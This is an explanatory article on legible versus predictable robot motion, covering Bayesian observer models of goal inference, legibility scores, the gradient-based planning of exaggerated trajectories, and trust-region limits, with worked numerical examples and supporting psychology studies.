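# Legible and Predictable Robot Motion as Signals of Intent

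## What are legible and predictable motion?

Legibility and predictability are properties of a robot's motion that depend on the person watching. Motion is legible when that person can tell early on what the robot is aiming for. It is predictable when it matches what someone who already knows the aim would expect. Both matter wherever a robot shares a workspace with people, who must decide where to put their hands while the robot is still moving and may have only its movement to judge by.

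A robot hand reaches for the right one of two bottles standing close together on a table. Anyone who knew the target would expect the hand to move straight to it. Someone who doesn't know the target learns little from the first half of that straight reach, because a hand heading for the left bottle would pass through nearly the same places. If the hand instead swings out to the right and then curves back in, the path is longer and looks slightly odd, but the watcher can rule out the left bottle almost at once and could pick that bottle up while the hand is still moving.

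The *observer* is the person or machine that watches the robot and draws conclusions from its behavior. The robot's *trajectory* is its path through space and its timing along that path. The *candidate goals* are the goals the observer considers possible, here the two bottles. In an *ambiguous scene* like this one, efficient motion toward one goal also looks like efficient motion toward another. The outward swing is an *exaggeration*, a deliberate departure from the efficient path that makes the actual goal stand out.

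Engineers plan most robot motion without considering observers. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015), a doctoral thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, calls such motion *functional*, meaning that it reaches the goal and avoids collisions. Functional motion is enough for an industrial robot packing parts on its own, but people may not find it natural, since it can include needless detours.

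*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) defines predictable motion as motion that matches what an observer would expect, given the goal. It defines legible motion as motion that enables an observer to infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. The definition includes speed because any successful reach eventually reveals its goal, such as when the fingers close on a bottle. It includes confidence because a slight drift to the right might influence the observer's guess but leave them unsure. Because the inferred goal must also be correct, a motion that quickly persuades the observer of the wrong goal is not legible.

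### Two inferences in opposite directions

The two definitions correspond to two inferences people make when they watch one another act. *'Obsessed with goals'* (Csibra and Gergely, 2007), a paper in developmental psychology, distinguishes them with the example of making coffee. Legibility concerns the inference from action to goal. If you see someone busy with a kettle and a jar, you may conclude that she is making coffee and expect a cup of it shortly. Predictability concerns the inference from goal to action. If you already know that she is making coffee, you can anticipate that she will fetch water, heat it and put coffee in some container.

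In everyday life, people both predict actions from goals and infer goals from actions. An observer who believes that someone is making coffee expects that person to reach for the coffee jar. If the person reaches for the box of tea bags instead, the observer concludes that they are making tea, or suspects that they have mistaken the box and says so.

Neither inference has a unique answer. There are countless ways to make coffee, and as Csibra and Gergely point out, one begins with planting a coffee plant in the garden. In the other direction, someone who pours water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water. Csibra and Gergely call these inverse problems, meaning that the available information does not determine the solution and the observer must make a further assumption.

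An observer could use several assumptions to infer an actor's goal. The observer might assume that an action aims at whatever similar actions have led to before, but this doesn't help with an action the observer has never seen. The observer might instead assume that the actor wants what the observer would want when moving that way. This works well between people but badly when the actor has a very different body, as many robots do. The assumption that the actor is being efficient carries over most easily to machines.

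### The principle of rational action

Psychologists call this assumption the principle of rational action. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) describes it as the assumption that actions "function to realize goal-states by the most efficient means available". Efficiency depends on the situation. A detour is efficient when a wall blocks the direct path, but not when the floor is open.

The best-known evidence comes from infants. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) reported a habituation study of one-year-olds. In this method, researchers show infants the same event repeatedly and then measure how long they look at changed versions. Longer looking suggests that the infants did not expect what they saw. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes the procedure and a later study that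 used it. The infants watched an animation in which a ball jumped over an obstacle to reach another ball. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed two endings, one in which the ball made the same jump and one in which it rolled straight to the other ball.

Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer at the familiar jump than at the new straight path, whereas infants who had only memorized the movement should have found the straight path more surprising. They seem to have understood the jump as a way to reach the other ball, and to have expected a shorter route once one was open. In a control condition, the obstacle stood behind the moving ball from the start, so the jump never served any purpose. Looking times in this condition were consistent with the prediction that infants would attribute no goal to the ball.

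Another experiment that Csibra describes is closer to the robot case because the infants never saw the goal achieved. A large ball chased a small one, which slipped through a narrow gap between two barriers while the large ball had to go around. Both then left the screen. When the experimenters widened the gap, twelve-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour than if it went straight through. Their surprise at the detour implies that they had inferred the large ball's goal from an unfinished action.

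Looking time is an indirect measure, and findings from infants watching two balls may not carry over to adults working beside a robot arm. Still, Csibra and Gergely list studies in which infants applied the same reasoning to hands, puppets, geometric shapes and robots, so the assumption of efficiency does not seem to require a human actor. But the observer must know what constrains the actor. Someone who cannot see an obstacle, or does not know that a joint is stiff, may think a sensible path is pointless and attribute the wrong goal.

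The principle accounts for both ways of reaching for the bottle. An observer who knows the target expects the efficient, straight path. An observer who doesn't know the target can ask which goal the motion so far would serve efficiently. Schachner and Carey (2013) state that when movements are an inefficient means to a possible goal, the inefficiency is evidence against that goal. The outward swing is a somewhat inefficient way to reach the right bottle and a much more inefficient way to reach the left one, so the observer settles on the right bottle.

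### From one property to two

Before 2013, roboticists mostly did not separate legibility from predictability. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, noted that the literature often described legibility as an effect of predictable, unsurprising motion. This assumption is reasonable and holds in many scenes. If there is one bottle on the table and the robot's hand moves toward it as expected, the observer can infer that the bottle is the goal because nothing else explains the motion.

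This way of thinking at least partly shaped methods for producing legible motion. Dragan and Srinivasa describe earlier systems that learned from demonstrations, on the assumption that motion people expect will also make the robot's purpose clear. Other systems made the robot's movements easier to see. That helps, but an observer who can see the hand clearly may still not know which bottle it is reaching for. Some roboticists borrowed techniques from animation. Terms were also used loosely. Dragan and Srinivasa cite a definition of legibility that required motion both to express intent and to match expectation. In a review of explainable robots, Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2020) found that authors still used terms such as "legibility" and "transparency" in different ways.

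Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa argued that predictability and legibility are fundamentally different properties and often contradict each other, because they involve inferences in opposite directions. An observer judging predictability already knows the goal and infers the motion, so other candidate goals don't matter. Legibility depends on those other goals because the observer has to infer the goal from the motion. If a second bottle is added to the table, the straight reach remains as predictable as before but becomes less legible. The researchers modeled each inference mathematically, and an experiment with human observers supported the predicted conflict.

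A robot that always moves as expected will fail to show its goal in ambiguous scenes, where the observer most needs to know it. Dragan's thesis concludes that where intent matters, the planner (the program that computes the robot's path) must be explicitly designed to produce legible motion.

Dragan and Srinivasa illustrate the difference with handwriting, which is where the word "legible" comes from. People write carefully when others need to read it, but in a diary they write out of habit and with as little effort as possible. A friend who opened the diary would expect this scrawl, which makes it predictable. Careful handwriting would be more legible, but it would surprise the friend. The friend's expectation depends on a belief about whom the writing is for. Similarly, people who assume that a robot moves only to get its job done will expect it to move with as little effort as possible,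 without trying to make its intent clear to them.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) still uses this distinction in its framework for robots that people can reasonably rely on, and gives examples of each property without the other. An assistive arm may carry a cup correctly without revealing whether it will hand the cup over or set it down. Conversely, a robot's goal may be obvious while its motion is jittery or changes abruptly, so a person nearby knows where the arm is going but cannot anticipate its next movement.

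### How people signal through movement

People adjusted their movements for the sake of observers before robots did. *Human Sensorimotor Communication* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo, 2013) proposed a theory of how they do it. Its standard example is a volleyball player who exaggerates a movement so that teammates can tell whether the pass will go left or right. The same movement makes the pass and signals its direction, unlike a spoken word or a pointing finger, which would be separate from the pass. The player accepts more effort or an awkward posture in return for better coordination, and in the theory weighs one against the other before deciding whether to signal and how much.

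According to the theory, the signaler exaggerates a movement in the direction that makes it differ more from the most likely alternatives. In a simulation with a reach to the left and a reach to the right, the altered movement differed from the ordinary one mainly near the beginning, where the two reaches overlapped, and came back toward it by the end. With three possible targets, the useful deviation depended on which alternative the observer had to rule out, so a movement is legible only relative to a particular set of candidate goals.

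Pezzulo and colleagues compared the theory with data from an experiment in which two people had to grasp a bottle-shaped object at the same moment, either near the top or near the bottom. Only one of them, the leader, knew which. Leaders raised their reach for a high grasp and lowered it for a low one, compared with how they moved when no signal was needed.

*Strategic communication and behavioral coupling in asymmetric joint action* (Vesper and Richardson, 2014) suggests that leaders exaggerate their movements to inform their partners, rather than as a side effect of concentrating or of moving with someone else. Pairs of participants tried to tap targets in synchrony, but only the leader knew where the targets were. Leaders lifted their hands higher, by an amount that varied with the distance to the target, which made the right target easier to identify. They did this when the partner could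 see the whole movement, but not when the experimenters hid part of it. In a second experiment, the exaggerated movements also helped independent observers predict the targets, so the information was in the movement and did not depend on any understanding between the partners.

People also use something like predictable motion when they coordinate with each other. Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues (2016), in *The role of shared visual information for joint action coordination*, asked 16 pairs to move a computer mouse to a target and arrive at the same time. With a partition between them, participants moved faster and kept their timing more constant, which made them easier to synchronize with. When they could see each other's screens and movements, they curved their paths more. The average area between the path and the direct line rose from 115 to about 125 square centimeters. How closely the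 partners' arrival times matched did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The parallel with robots is loose, since both partners knew the target and the extra curvature conveyed timing rather than a goal. But the study suggests that people choose between regular and expressive movement depending on what their partner can see.

For people too, exaggerating or otherwise altering a movement to inform or mislead an onlooker makes the action harder to carry out. Pezzulo and colleagues mention football players who disguise a penalty kick and miss the goal.

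Animators developed similar devices through craft. One is *anticipation*, a small movement that prepares the audience for what is coming, as when a character crouches before a jump. Another is exaggeration, which Dragan notes is among the twelve principles of animation associated with Disney. Roboticists had already programmed anticipation into robots by hand, but in Dragan's work the exaggerated sideways swing came from the calculations of a planner told only to make the correct goal easy to infer.

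## How can a robot calculate what an observer will infer?

To make a robot's goal easy to infer, a planner must predict, before the robot moves, what an observer would conclude from the motion. This requires an *observer model*, a mathematical description of how the observer infers goals from behavior. The usual model is based on inverse planning. Planning finds efficient actions for a given goal, and the observer reverses this process by inferring the goal from the actions.

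In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) turned this idea into a calculation and tested it on people. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. Across 99 animations, the best version of the calculation had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings.

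The dot moved in single steps on a small grid. A robot arm moves continuously and has many joints, so the calculation has to handle whole trajectories. Dragan and colleagues developed a version that does, and most later work on legible motion uses it or something close to it.

### From cost to probability

The model starts with a *cost function*, C, which scores each trajectory by how inefficient the observer would find it. If the observer expects the hand to take the shortest way, C can be the length of the path. Dragan mostly uses half the squared velocity, added up over the movement, which is lowest for a straight line at constant speed. C can also include a penalty for passing close to obstacles. It describes the observer's expectations, which may have little to do with how much energy the movement uses or how much it wears the robot.

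An observer who expected the cheapest trajectory and ruled out all others could make no sense of a robot that strayed by a millimeter. The model therefore treats every trajectory as possible and costly ones as less likely:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(−C)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(−C) is the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power −C. So each additional unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.72 times less likely, and two additional units make it more than seven times less likely.

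The exponential form comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which used it to model drivers' routes and infer their destinations from partial trips. Dragan derives it for robot motion by supposing that we know only the average cost of the trajectories the observer expects. Many probability distributions over trajectories have that average. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out one, because any other would add an unfounded assumption, and this distribution has the exponential form.

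The derivation also produces a multiplier on C that sets how fast probability falls as cost rises. Dragan absorbs it into C, so the scale of C still matters. Measuring a path in centimeters instead of meters would multiply its cost by a hundred, and the modeled observer would consider detours much less likely unless the multiplier shrank to compensate. Baker and colleagues keep the multiplier separate and fit it to people's judgments. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) divides the cost by a parameter that represents inattention. As this parameter grows, differences in cost matter less, until a completely distracted pedestrian finds all the candidate goals equally likely.

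The same expression provides a *predictability score*:

Predictability = exp(−C)

The score lies between 0 and 1, and the lowest-cost trajectory to the goal has the highest score. It is useful for comparing trajectories that share a start and a goal, but of little use for comparing trajectories to different goals, because even a perfect route to a distant object has a high cost and therefore a low score. Pagliarani and colleagues instead use the average log-probability per time step, which makes the score less dependent on the number of steps.

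### From the motion so far to the goal

Suppose that the robot started at S, has reached a point Q, and may be heading for any of several goals. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal G:

P(G | motion so far) ∝ P(motion so far | G) × P(G)

The last factor is the *prior*, the probability the observer gave to G before the robot moved. The middle factor is the *likelihood*, how probable the observed motion would be if G were the goal. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities of all candidate goals add up to 1 gives the *posterior probability*, the probability the observer gives to G after seeing part of the motion.

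The likelihood is the difficult part, because the robot could complete its motion in infinitely many ways. Dragan and Srinivasa consider all trajectories from S to G, weight each by its probability, and ask what share of the total belongs to those that begin with the observed motion. If the cost of a trajectory is the sum of the costs of its parts, this share is:

P(motion so far | G) ∝ exp(−C(motion so far)) × [sum over all paths from Q to G of exp(−C)] / [sum over all paths from S to G of exp(−C)]

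For continuous motion, the sums are integrals. When there are few dimensions, as for a dot on a grid, a computer can evaluate them exactly, but doing so takes a lot of computation for an arm with many joints. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore use Laplace's method, which replaces each integral with a single term for the lowest-cost trajectory. Probability falls exponentially as cost rises, so trajectories close to that one contribute most of the total.

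The approximation treats the cost as a bowl with the lowest-cost path at the bottom. The slope there is zero, so cost rises with the square of the deviation from that path. The integral then equals exp(−cost of the lowest-cost path) times a factor that depends on how steeply the sides of the bowl rise. When C is quadratic, as squared velocity is, the model treats this factor as a constant that drops out. For other cost functions, dropping it is a further approximation.

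The cost of the best path from a point to a goal is the *cost-to-go*, written V. With V(Q, G) for the cost-to-go from the robot's present position and V(S, G) for the cost-to-go from its start, the likelihood becomes:

P(motion so far | G) ∝ exp(−[C(motion so far) + V(Q, G) − V(S, G)])

The expression in square brackets measures the robot's detour by comparing the lowest-cost path to G that includes the observed motion with the lowest-cost path to G overall. If the robot has moved efficiently toward G, there is no detour and the likelihood of G is at its maximum. If even the best remaining path would leave the total cost far above the minimum, G is probably not the robot's goal.

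### Why the route drops out

The cost already spent, C(motion so far), is the same number whichever goal the observer considers. It multiplies the likelihood of every candidate goal by the same factor, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. What remains is:

P(G | motion so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(V(S, G) − V(Q, G))

The difference V(S, G) − V(Q, G) is the robot's progress toward G, measured by how much the cost of reaching G has fallen. The observer in this model compares the robot's progress toward each goal and ignores the path it took. A hand that circles the table twice before stopping at Q produces the same posterior as one that goes there directly, because the circling is equally wasteful for every goal.

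Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, proved a corresponding result for programs that infer where a traveler is going. Their example is an airport surveillance system that infers which gate a person is heading to. Although the person may cross the terminal many times to buy a newspaper, get coffee and find a bathroom, the system needs only the entrance they used and their present location to rank the gates by probability. It can also calculate in advance a radius around each gate within which that gate must be the most probable destination.

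The cost of the motion so far cancels only if the model compares costs by subtraction and uses the same cost function for every goal. Some goal-recognition programs instead divide one cost by the other, which keeps the cost so far in the formula. Masters and Sardina note that this ratio is known to match human reasoning about goals well. Dragan's more general equation allows a different cost function for each goal, so the way a robot moves can matter as well as its position. For example, if an observer expects a robot to hold a cup level on the way to a table but not on the way to a sink, holding the cup level is evidence that the robot is going to the table.

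People's judgments do not quite follow the simplified formula either. In some of Baker and colleagues' mazes, a wall stood between the dot and the goals, and a gap in the wall gave a shorter path to goal B. When the dot went around the wall instead, participants rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the dot's latest steps were consistent with both. The formula can account for this, because a dot that has gone around the wall has made less progress toward B than toward A. But when the dot then took one step clearly toward B, participants switched to B at once. A version of the model that assumed a single fixed goal still gave A the higher probability, because one step could not outweigh the earlier detour.

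The version that correlated at 0.97 with the ratings allowed the dot to change its goal along the way, while the fixed-goal version reached 0.82. In a second experiment, participants saw the whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier moment. The correlations were 0.95 for the changing-goal version and 0.57 for the fixed-goal version. People seem to give recent movement more weight than a fixed-goal model does, so they may judge two robots at the same point differently if one is turning left and the other right.

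The high correlations are also weaker evidence for inverse planning than they seem. A crude rule based only on the dot's latest step reached a correlation of 0.96 in the first experiment, because every method gave similar answers for most of the animations. The rule's large errors all came from the mazes with a gap, where the earlier path contained information missing from the latest step.

With the simplified formula, erratic movement also never lowers the model's confidence in the robot's goal, whereas a person might suspect a fault. Masters and Sardina, in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, show that cost-based methods can give counterintuitive results even when the agent is only slightly inefficient.

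### The two bottles in numbers

The earlier example with two bottles shows how the formula works. The hand starts at (0, 0), the right bottle is at (1, 4), and the left bottle is at (−1, 4). The right bottle is the actual goal, but the observer initially thinks both are equally likely. C is the length of the path, so every cost is a distance. Path length isn't quadratic, so the best-path approximation is rougher here than for squared velocity.

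Both bottles are 4.12 units from the start. Halfway along the straight reach, at (0.5, 2), the hand is 2.06 units from the right bottle and 2.50 from the left one, so it has made 0.44 units more progress toward the right bottle. The posterior probability that the right bottle is the target is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−0.44)), or 0.61, which is only a little better than the 0.5 an observer would get by guessing.

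Now suppose the hand swings out to (1.5, 2) and then goes straight to the right bottle. At the turning point it is again 2.06 units from the right bottle, but 3.20 from the left one. The difference in progress is 1.14 units, and the posterior for the right bottle is 0.76. The whole path is 4.56 units long, 11% longer than the straight one.

The likelihoods show where the gain comes from. In this table, a likelihood of 1 means that the motion so far involves no detour.

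| Position of the hand | Detour if the goal is the right bottle | Detour if the goal is the left bottle | Likelihood, right bottle | Likelihood, left bottle | Posterior, right bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), straight reach | 0 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| (1.5, 2), outward swing | 0.44 | 1.58 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.76 |

The swing makes the motion about a third less likely if the robot is reaching for the right bottle, and about two thirds less likely if it is reaching for the left. The posterior depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods, so the right bottle ends up more probable.

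These probabilities depend on the cost function's scale, which is arbitrary in this example. If each unit of distance counted five times as much, the straight reach would already give 0.90 at the halfway point. The swing would still be more informative than the straight reach. The model is more reliable for ranking trajectories than for predicting how sure a particular person will be.

The result also depends on the observer's prior. An observer who initially thought the left bottle was four times as likely to be the target as the right one would give the right bottle a probability of 0.28 at the halfway point of the straight reach and 0.44 at the turning point of the swing. The swing helps, but this observer would still wrongly favor the left bottle. Dragan assumes equal priors and notes that the task and the robot's previous actions could supply better ones.

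### Scoring a whole trajectory

The posterior describes one moment. To judge a complete trajectory, Dragan and Srinivasa average the posterior of the actual goal over the whole movement and give early moments more weight:

Legibility = ∫ P(actual goal | motion up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A typical weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. It falls steadily to zero on arrival, so the observer's earliest inferences count most. The *legibility score* is high only if the posterior probability of the actual goal rises early and stays high. A different weighting function changes the shape of the most legible trajectory, moving the exaggeration earlier or later.

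With this weight and a constant speed, the straight reach to the right bottle scores 0.58 for legibility and 0.016 for predictability. The swing scores 0.64 and 0.010, so it is more legible but less predictable. The legibility scores differ by less than the posteriors at the halfway point, 0.61 and 0.76, because both motions start from the same place with a posterior of 0.5, and the legibility score gives the most weight to those first moments.

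Dragan and Srinivasa calculated both scores for two reaches by HERB, a two-armed mobile robot. The more direct reach scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility, while the exaggerated one scored 0.42 and 0.67. Here, too, the exaggerated motion was slightly more legible but clearly less predictable.

### When the two properties agree and when they conflict

According to Goyal and colleagues, predictable motion maximizes the likelihood of the motion given the goal, P(motion | goal), while legible motion maximizes the posterior probability of the goal given the motion, P(goal | motion). Bayes' rule connects the two, but only the posterior takes the other candidate goals into account.

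Dragan attributes the conflict to the difference between inferring a goal and conveying one. The observer holds the motion fixed and searches over goals, choosing the one with the greatest likelihood if the priors are equal, while the robot holds the goal fixed and searches over motions. The most probable motion for reaching the right bottle may therefore not be the motion that makes that goal most probable to an observer. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) observe that a robot can raise the posterior of its goal by moving as someone would expect for that goal or by moving as nobody would expect for the others. In an ambiguous scene, doing more of one means doing less of the other.

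When path length is the cost and there are two goals, the posterior probability of the actual goal rises fastest if the robot moves in the direction halfway between straight toward that goal and straight away from the other. If those two directions are the same, the efficient motion is also the most informative. The more they differ, the more the robot can gain by leaving the efficient path. At the start of the reach for the right bottle, the halfway direction points sideways, so the most informative first movement does not bring the hand any farther forward.

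Suppose that a robot stands in the middle of a corridor and may be going to either end. Moving toward one end also means moving away from the other, so the most predictable motion is also the most legible. With the same scale as in the bottle example, the posterior probability of the robot's actual goal is already 0.88 after one unit of travel. Goyal and colleagues use this case to show that predictability and legibility coincide when the robot's efficient motion toward its actual goal would be very unlikely if it had any other goal.

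Goals that lie in very different directions from the start are close to the corridor case. If we move the left bottle to (−4, 1), it is as far from the start as before, but its direction is now at a right angle to that of the right bottle. The straight reach then gives a posterior of 0.93 at the halfway point, so exaggeration can raise it only a little.

If the bottles stand only half a unit apart, at (0.25, 4) and (−0.25, 4), the halfway posterior of the straight reach falls to 0.51. Dragan and Srinivasa find that scenes like this need more exaggeration. With path length as the cost, the posterior cannot rise above 0.62 however much the robot exaggerates, because the hand can never be more than half a unit closer to one bottle than to the other. Squared velocity has no such limit, so a planner that uses it can keep gaining legibility by moving ever farther out, unless a trust region caps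 the cost.

The scale of the scene has a similar effect. Halving every distance in the original example lowers the posterior halfway along the straight reach from 0.61 to 0.55. Dragan and Srinivasa explain that when everything is close together, the robot could still turn to the other goal with little loss of efficiency, so its motion so far is weaker evidence of its goal.

If the actual goal is a third bottle at (0, 4), between the other two, its posterior probability is 0.36 halfway along the straight reach, at (0, 2), and each neighbor's is 0.32. If the hand moves half a unit to the right, the middle bottle's probability falls to 0.35 and the right bottle's rises to 0.40. Moving left raises the left bottle's probability in the same way. Since moving away from one neighbor brings the hand closer to the other, the straight path is the most legible one available. Predictability and legibility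 therefore favor the same path, as they do in the corridor, but the observer still can't tell where the hand is going. In a crowded scene, the robot may have no legible motion to choose.

### What the observer model assumes

The formula needs a list of candidate goals, and the robot's list must match the observer's. The posterior probabilities of the listed goals always add up to 1, so the model cannot represent an observer who thinks that the robot has some other goal or has broken down. If the observer is considering a third bottle that is missing from the robot's list, a swing away from the second bottle may point straight at the third.

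The robot must also know the cost function C, and the usual assumption is that the observer shares it. Pagliarani and colleagues call this assumption convenient but restrictive, since people rarely have an explicit cost in mind and need not reproduce the robot's calculations. They suggest asking people to demonstrate or approve motions for a known goal and fitting a probability distribution to the results. Whenever a person stepped in to correct the robot, the correction would count as evidence that they had not expected the motion. The fitted distribution would replace exp(−C), and Bayes' rule would work as before. The estimate would hold only for the kinds of people and situations that supplied the data.

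The legibility score averages over the whole trajectory, so it also assumes that the observer sees all of it. Yammanuru and colleagues point out that obstacles or limited sensor range usually hide part of the trajectory. If a robot exaggerates its motion behind a shelf, it lengthens its path without helping anyone infer its goal. Their alternative counts only the portions that each observer can see. Inattention is a separate problem, because someone looking at a phone may have a clear view of the robot but notice little of what it does.

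Finally, the calculation assumes an observer who doesn't expect the robot to exaggerate its motion as a signal. An observer who knew that the robot exaggerates would expect a swing to the right for the right bottle and a swing to the left for the left one, and might find a straight reach puzzling. The outward swing would then be the predictable motion, and C would no longer describe what the observer expects.

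## How is legible motion generated, and how much exaggeration is too much?

The legibility score can rank existing trajectories, but a planner must also find good ones among infinitely many possibilities. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) uses gradient ascent to do this. The planner takes one trajectory, calculates which small changes would raise its score fastest, makes them and repeats the process.

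### The algorithm

The planner represents a trajectory as a list of waypoints, which are the robot's positions at successive moments. The first and last waypoints stay fixed at the start and the goal. The planner then works as follows:

1. Start from the most predictable trajectory, which for squared velocity is a straight line at constant speed.
2. For each waypoint, calculate the gradient of the legibility score. This is the direction in which moving the waypoint would raise the score fastest, together with the rate of increase.
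3. Combine these separate pushes into one smooth change to the whole path.
4. Take a small step in that direction and go back to step 2.

Let P be the posterior probability of the actual goal when the robot is at a given waypoint. With two candidate goals, the gradient is proportional to:

f(t) × P × (1 − P) × (slope of V for the other goal − slope of V for the actual goal)

The slope of V gives the direction and rate of the fastest increase in cost-to-go. The last factor points in the direction that most increases the other goal's cost-to-go relative to the actual goal's. For a hand reaching for the right-hand bottle of two, this direction is to the right. The factor P(1 − P) is largest when the observer is undecided and shrinks to zero as the observer becomes sure. In the earlier example, it is 0.25 at the start, 0.24 halfway along the straight reach and 0.18 at the turning point of the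 swing. Because f(t) gives more weight to early waypoints, the planner changes the path most at early points where the observer is still unsure.

This formula produces exaggeration, although the algorithm has no explicit rule for it. The gradient pushes the waypoints to the right, but the last one has to stay at the bottle, so the path curves back.

If each waypoint moved only according to its own gradient, the path could develop kinks. Step 3 prevents this with a matrix M, which contains the second derivatives of C:

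new trajectory = old trajectory + (1/η) × M⁻¹ × gradient

A larger η gives a smaller step. When C is squared velocity, multiplying by M⁻¹ spreads each push along the whole path, so that its effect fades evenly to zero at the two fixed ends. A push that moves the middle waypoint one centimeter to the right also moves the waypoints at one quarter and three quarters of the path half a centimeter to the right.

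### How the scene affects the path

When two goals are far apart, a small bend in the path brings the posterior close to 1, and P(1 − P) almost vanishes, so further rounds change little. When the goals are close together, the observer stays undecided for longer and the planner keeps bending the path. With more than two goals, each alternative adds a push weighted by its probability. If the goal is the middle one of three bottles, the pushes from its two neighbors cancel and the path stays straight.

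Emphasis on early motion is still common. Goyal and colleagues' controller for a robot moving down a hallway uses a weight that falls linearly with time. Legibility is one of several terms it optimizes, and it also predicts how nearby people will move.

Even when Dragan and Srinivasa used a C that penalizes coming close to an obstacle, the planner moved the path much closer to it than an observer would expect, because this made the actual goal easier to distinguish from the other one. Making motion more legible can therefore reduce clearance, so a designer who needs a guaranteed minimum distance would have to impose it as a separate rule.

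Obstacles also make V, the cost-to-go, harder to calculate. A simple formula gives V when the cost is squared velocity and the space is open. Otherwise the planner may need to approximate V for every candidate goal. Dragan and Srinivasa note that even a poor approximation could be good enough, as long as the error has little effect on legibility.

Gradient ascent also climbs to a nearby peak of the score, which may not be the highest. For example, a search that starts with a path to the left of an obstacle may never find a better one on the right if every path in between goes through the obstacle. The score can have several peaks even without obstacles. Dragan and Srinivasa often found that different starting paths led to different results, and the most predictable path is not always a good place to start.

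Dragan addresses this problem for motion planning in general. One remedy is to let the planner choose among several final positions of the arm, since there is usually more than one way to grasp an object. Another is to predict from past attempts which choice will work. In tests that measured ordinary planning cost rather than legibility, two prediction methods trained on a wide range of cluttered scenes made choices whose final cost was about 8% above the best available, compared with about 62% for random choices.

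The legibility algorithm can also run in real time on an arm with seven joints, if C is the squared velocity of the joints. Dragan and Srinivasa's example produced a swing similar to those in two dimensions. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because they did not know what motion people expect from such an arm.

### Why the score can reward absurd detours

The algorithm does not always converge to a reasonable amount of exaggeration. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that when there are two goals and efficiency is measured by squared velocity, the gradient at every waypoint points in the direction from the other goal toward the actual one and vanishes only at infinity, so the planner can always raise the score by moving the path farther in that direction.

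The two bottles, at (1, 4) and (−1, 4), show why. Suppose the cost-to-go is half the squared distance to a bottle, as it is when the rest of the movement takes one unit of time. A hand x units to the right of the center line has made 2x units more progress toward the right bottle than toward the left one. Each further unit to the right adds 2 to this difference, so the posterior for the right bottle keeps rising toward 1.

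With path length as the cost, the posterior has a ceiling, but very strange motion can still score well. Suppose the hand travels from (0, 0) to (10, 2) before turning back. At the turning point, it is 9.22 units from the right bottle and 11.18 from the left. The posterior for the right bottle is 0.88, higher than for the moderate swing, even though the whole path is 4.7 times as long as the straight one. A person watching would probably decide that the robot was broken or reaching for something else. The model cannot represent that conclusion because it includes only the two bottles as possible goals.

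A third hypothesis, "something else", lets the observer reach that conclusion. In this illustration, it has the same prior weight as each bottle and an arbitrary fixed likelihood of 0.05 for any motion. Because this likelihood does not depend on the cost of the motion so far, that cost no longer cancels, and a long detour makes both bottles less probable.

| Position of the hand | Length of whole path, relative to straight | Right bottle, two hypotheses | Right bottle, three hypotheses | "Something else" |
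|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), straight reach | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| (1.5, 2), moderate detour | 1.1 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| (3, 2), large detour | 1.6 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| (10, 2), extreme detour | 4.7 | 0.88 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

The moderate detour still helps, but the large one is no better than the straight reach, and after the extreme one the observer no longer believes the hand is reaching for either bottle. For a hand turning back at this height, the best turning point is now about 1.85 units to the right of the center line. If the fixed likelihood were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the best turning point would be nearly 2.5 units to the right. The right amount of exaggeration therefore depends on how readily the observer suspects that something is wrong.

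### The trust region and its test

Dragan and Srinivasa keep the observer model as it is but restrict the planner to motion for which they consider it reliable. They add a constraint:

C(trajectory) ≤ β

The trajectories with a cost C no greater than the limit β form the *trust region*. While the path's cost is below β, the algorithm runs as before. Once the cost reaches β, the planner removes the part of each step that would raise it and corrects any overshoot. The path can still change shape, but any increase in cost along one part must be offset by a decrease elsewhere. At the limit, each step follows the gradient of legibility minus λC, and the planner recalculates the multiplier λ at every step.

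Dragan and Srinivasa expected legibility to improve at first as they raised the limit, then get worse. To test this, they made videos of a dot moving toward one of two goals. Six of the seven trajectories had limits of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. The seventh, labeled 0, was the most predictable trajectory. Each participant watched one slow, 28-second video and stopped it when they felt confident about the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a correct one scored more the earlier it came. The researchers recruited 320 people online and obtained 297 usable responses.

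Every limit of 20 or more produced significantly higher scores than the predictable trajectory, and the mean score was highest at 40. The effect was fairly large. Dragan and Srinivasa report that the limit explained about 20% of the variation in scores. Above 40, the mean did not fall significantly, even at 320.

The distribution of individual scores suggested that stopping times were an incomplete measure. With the largest limit, people either guessed very early or waited until the end, so these times gave little information about the middle of the motion. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore ran a follow-up with 90 people and limits of 0, 40 and 320, in which everyone watched the first half of a trajectory, named the goal and rated their confidence.

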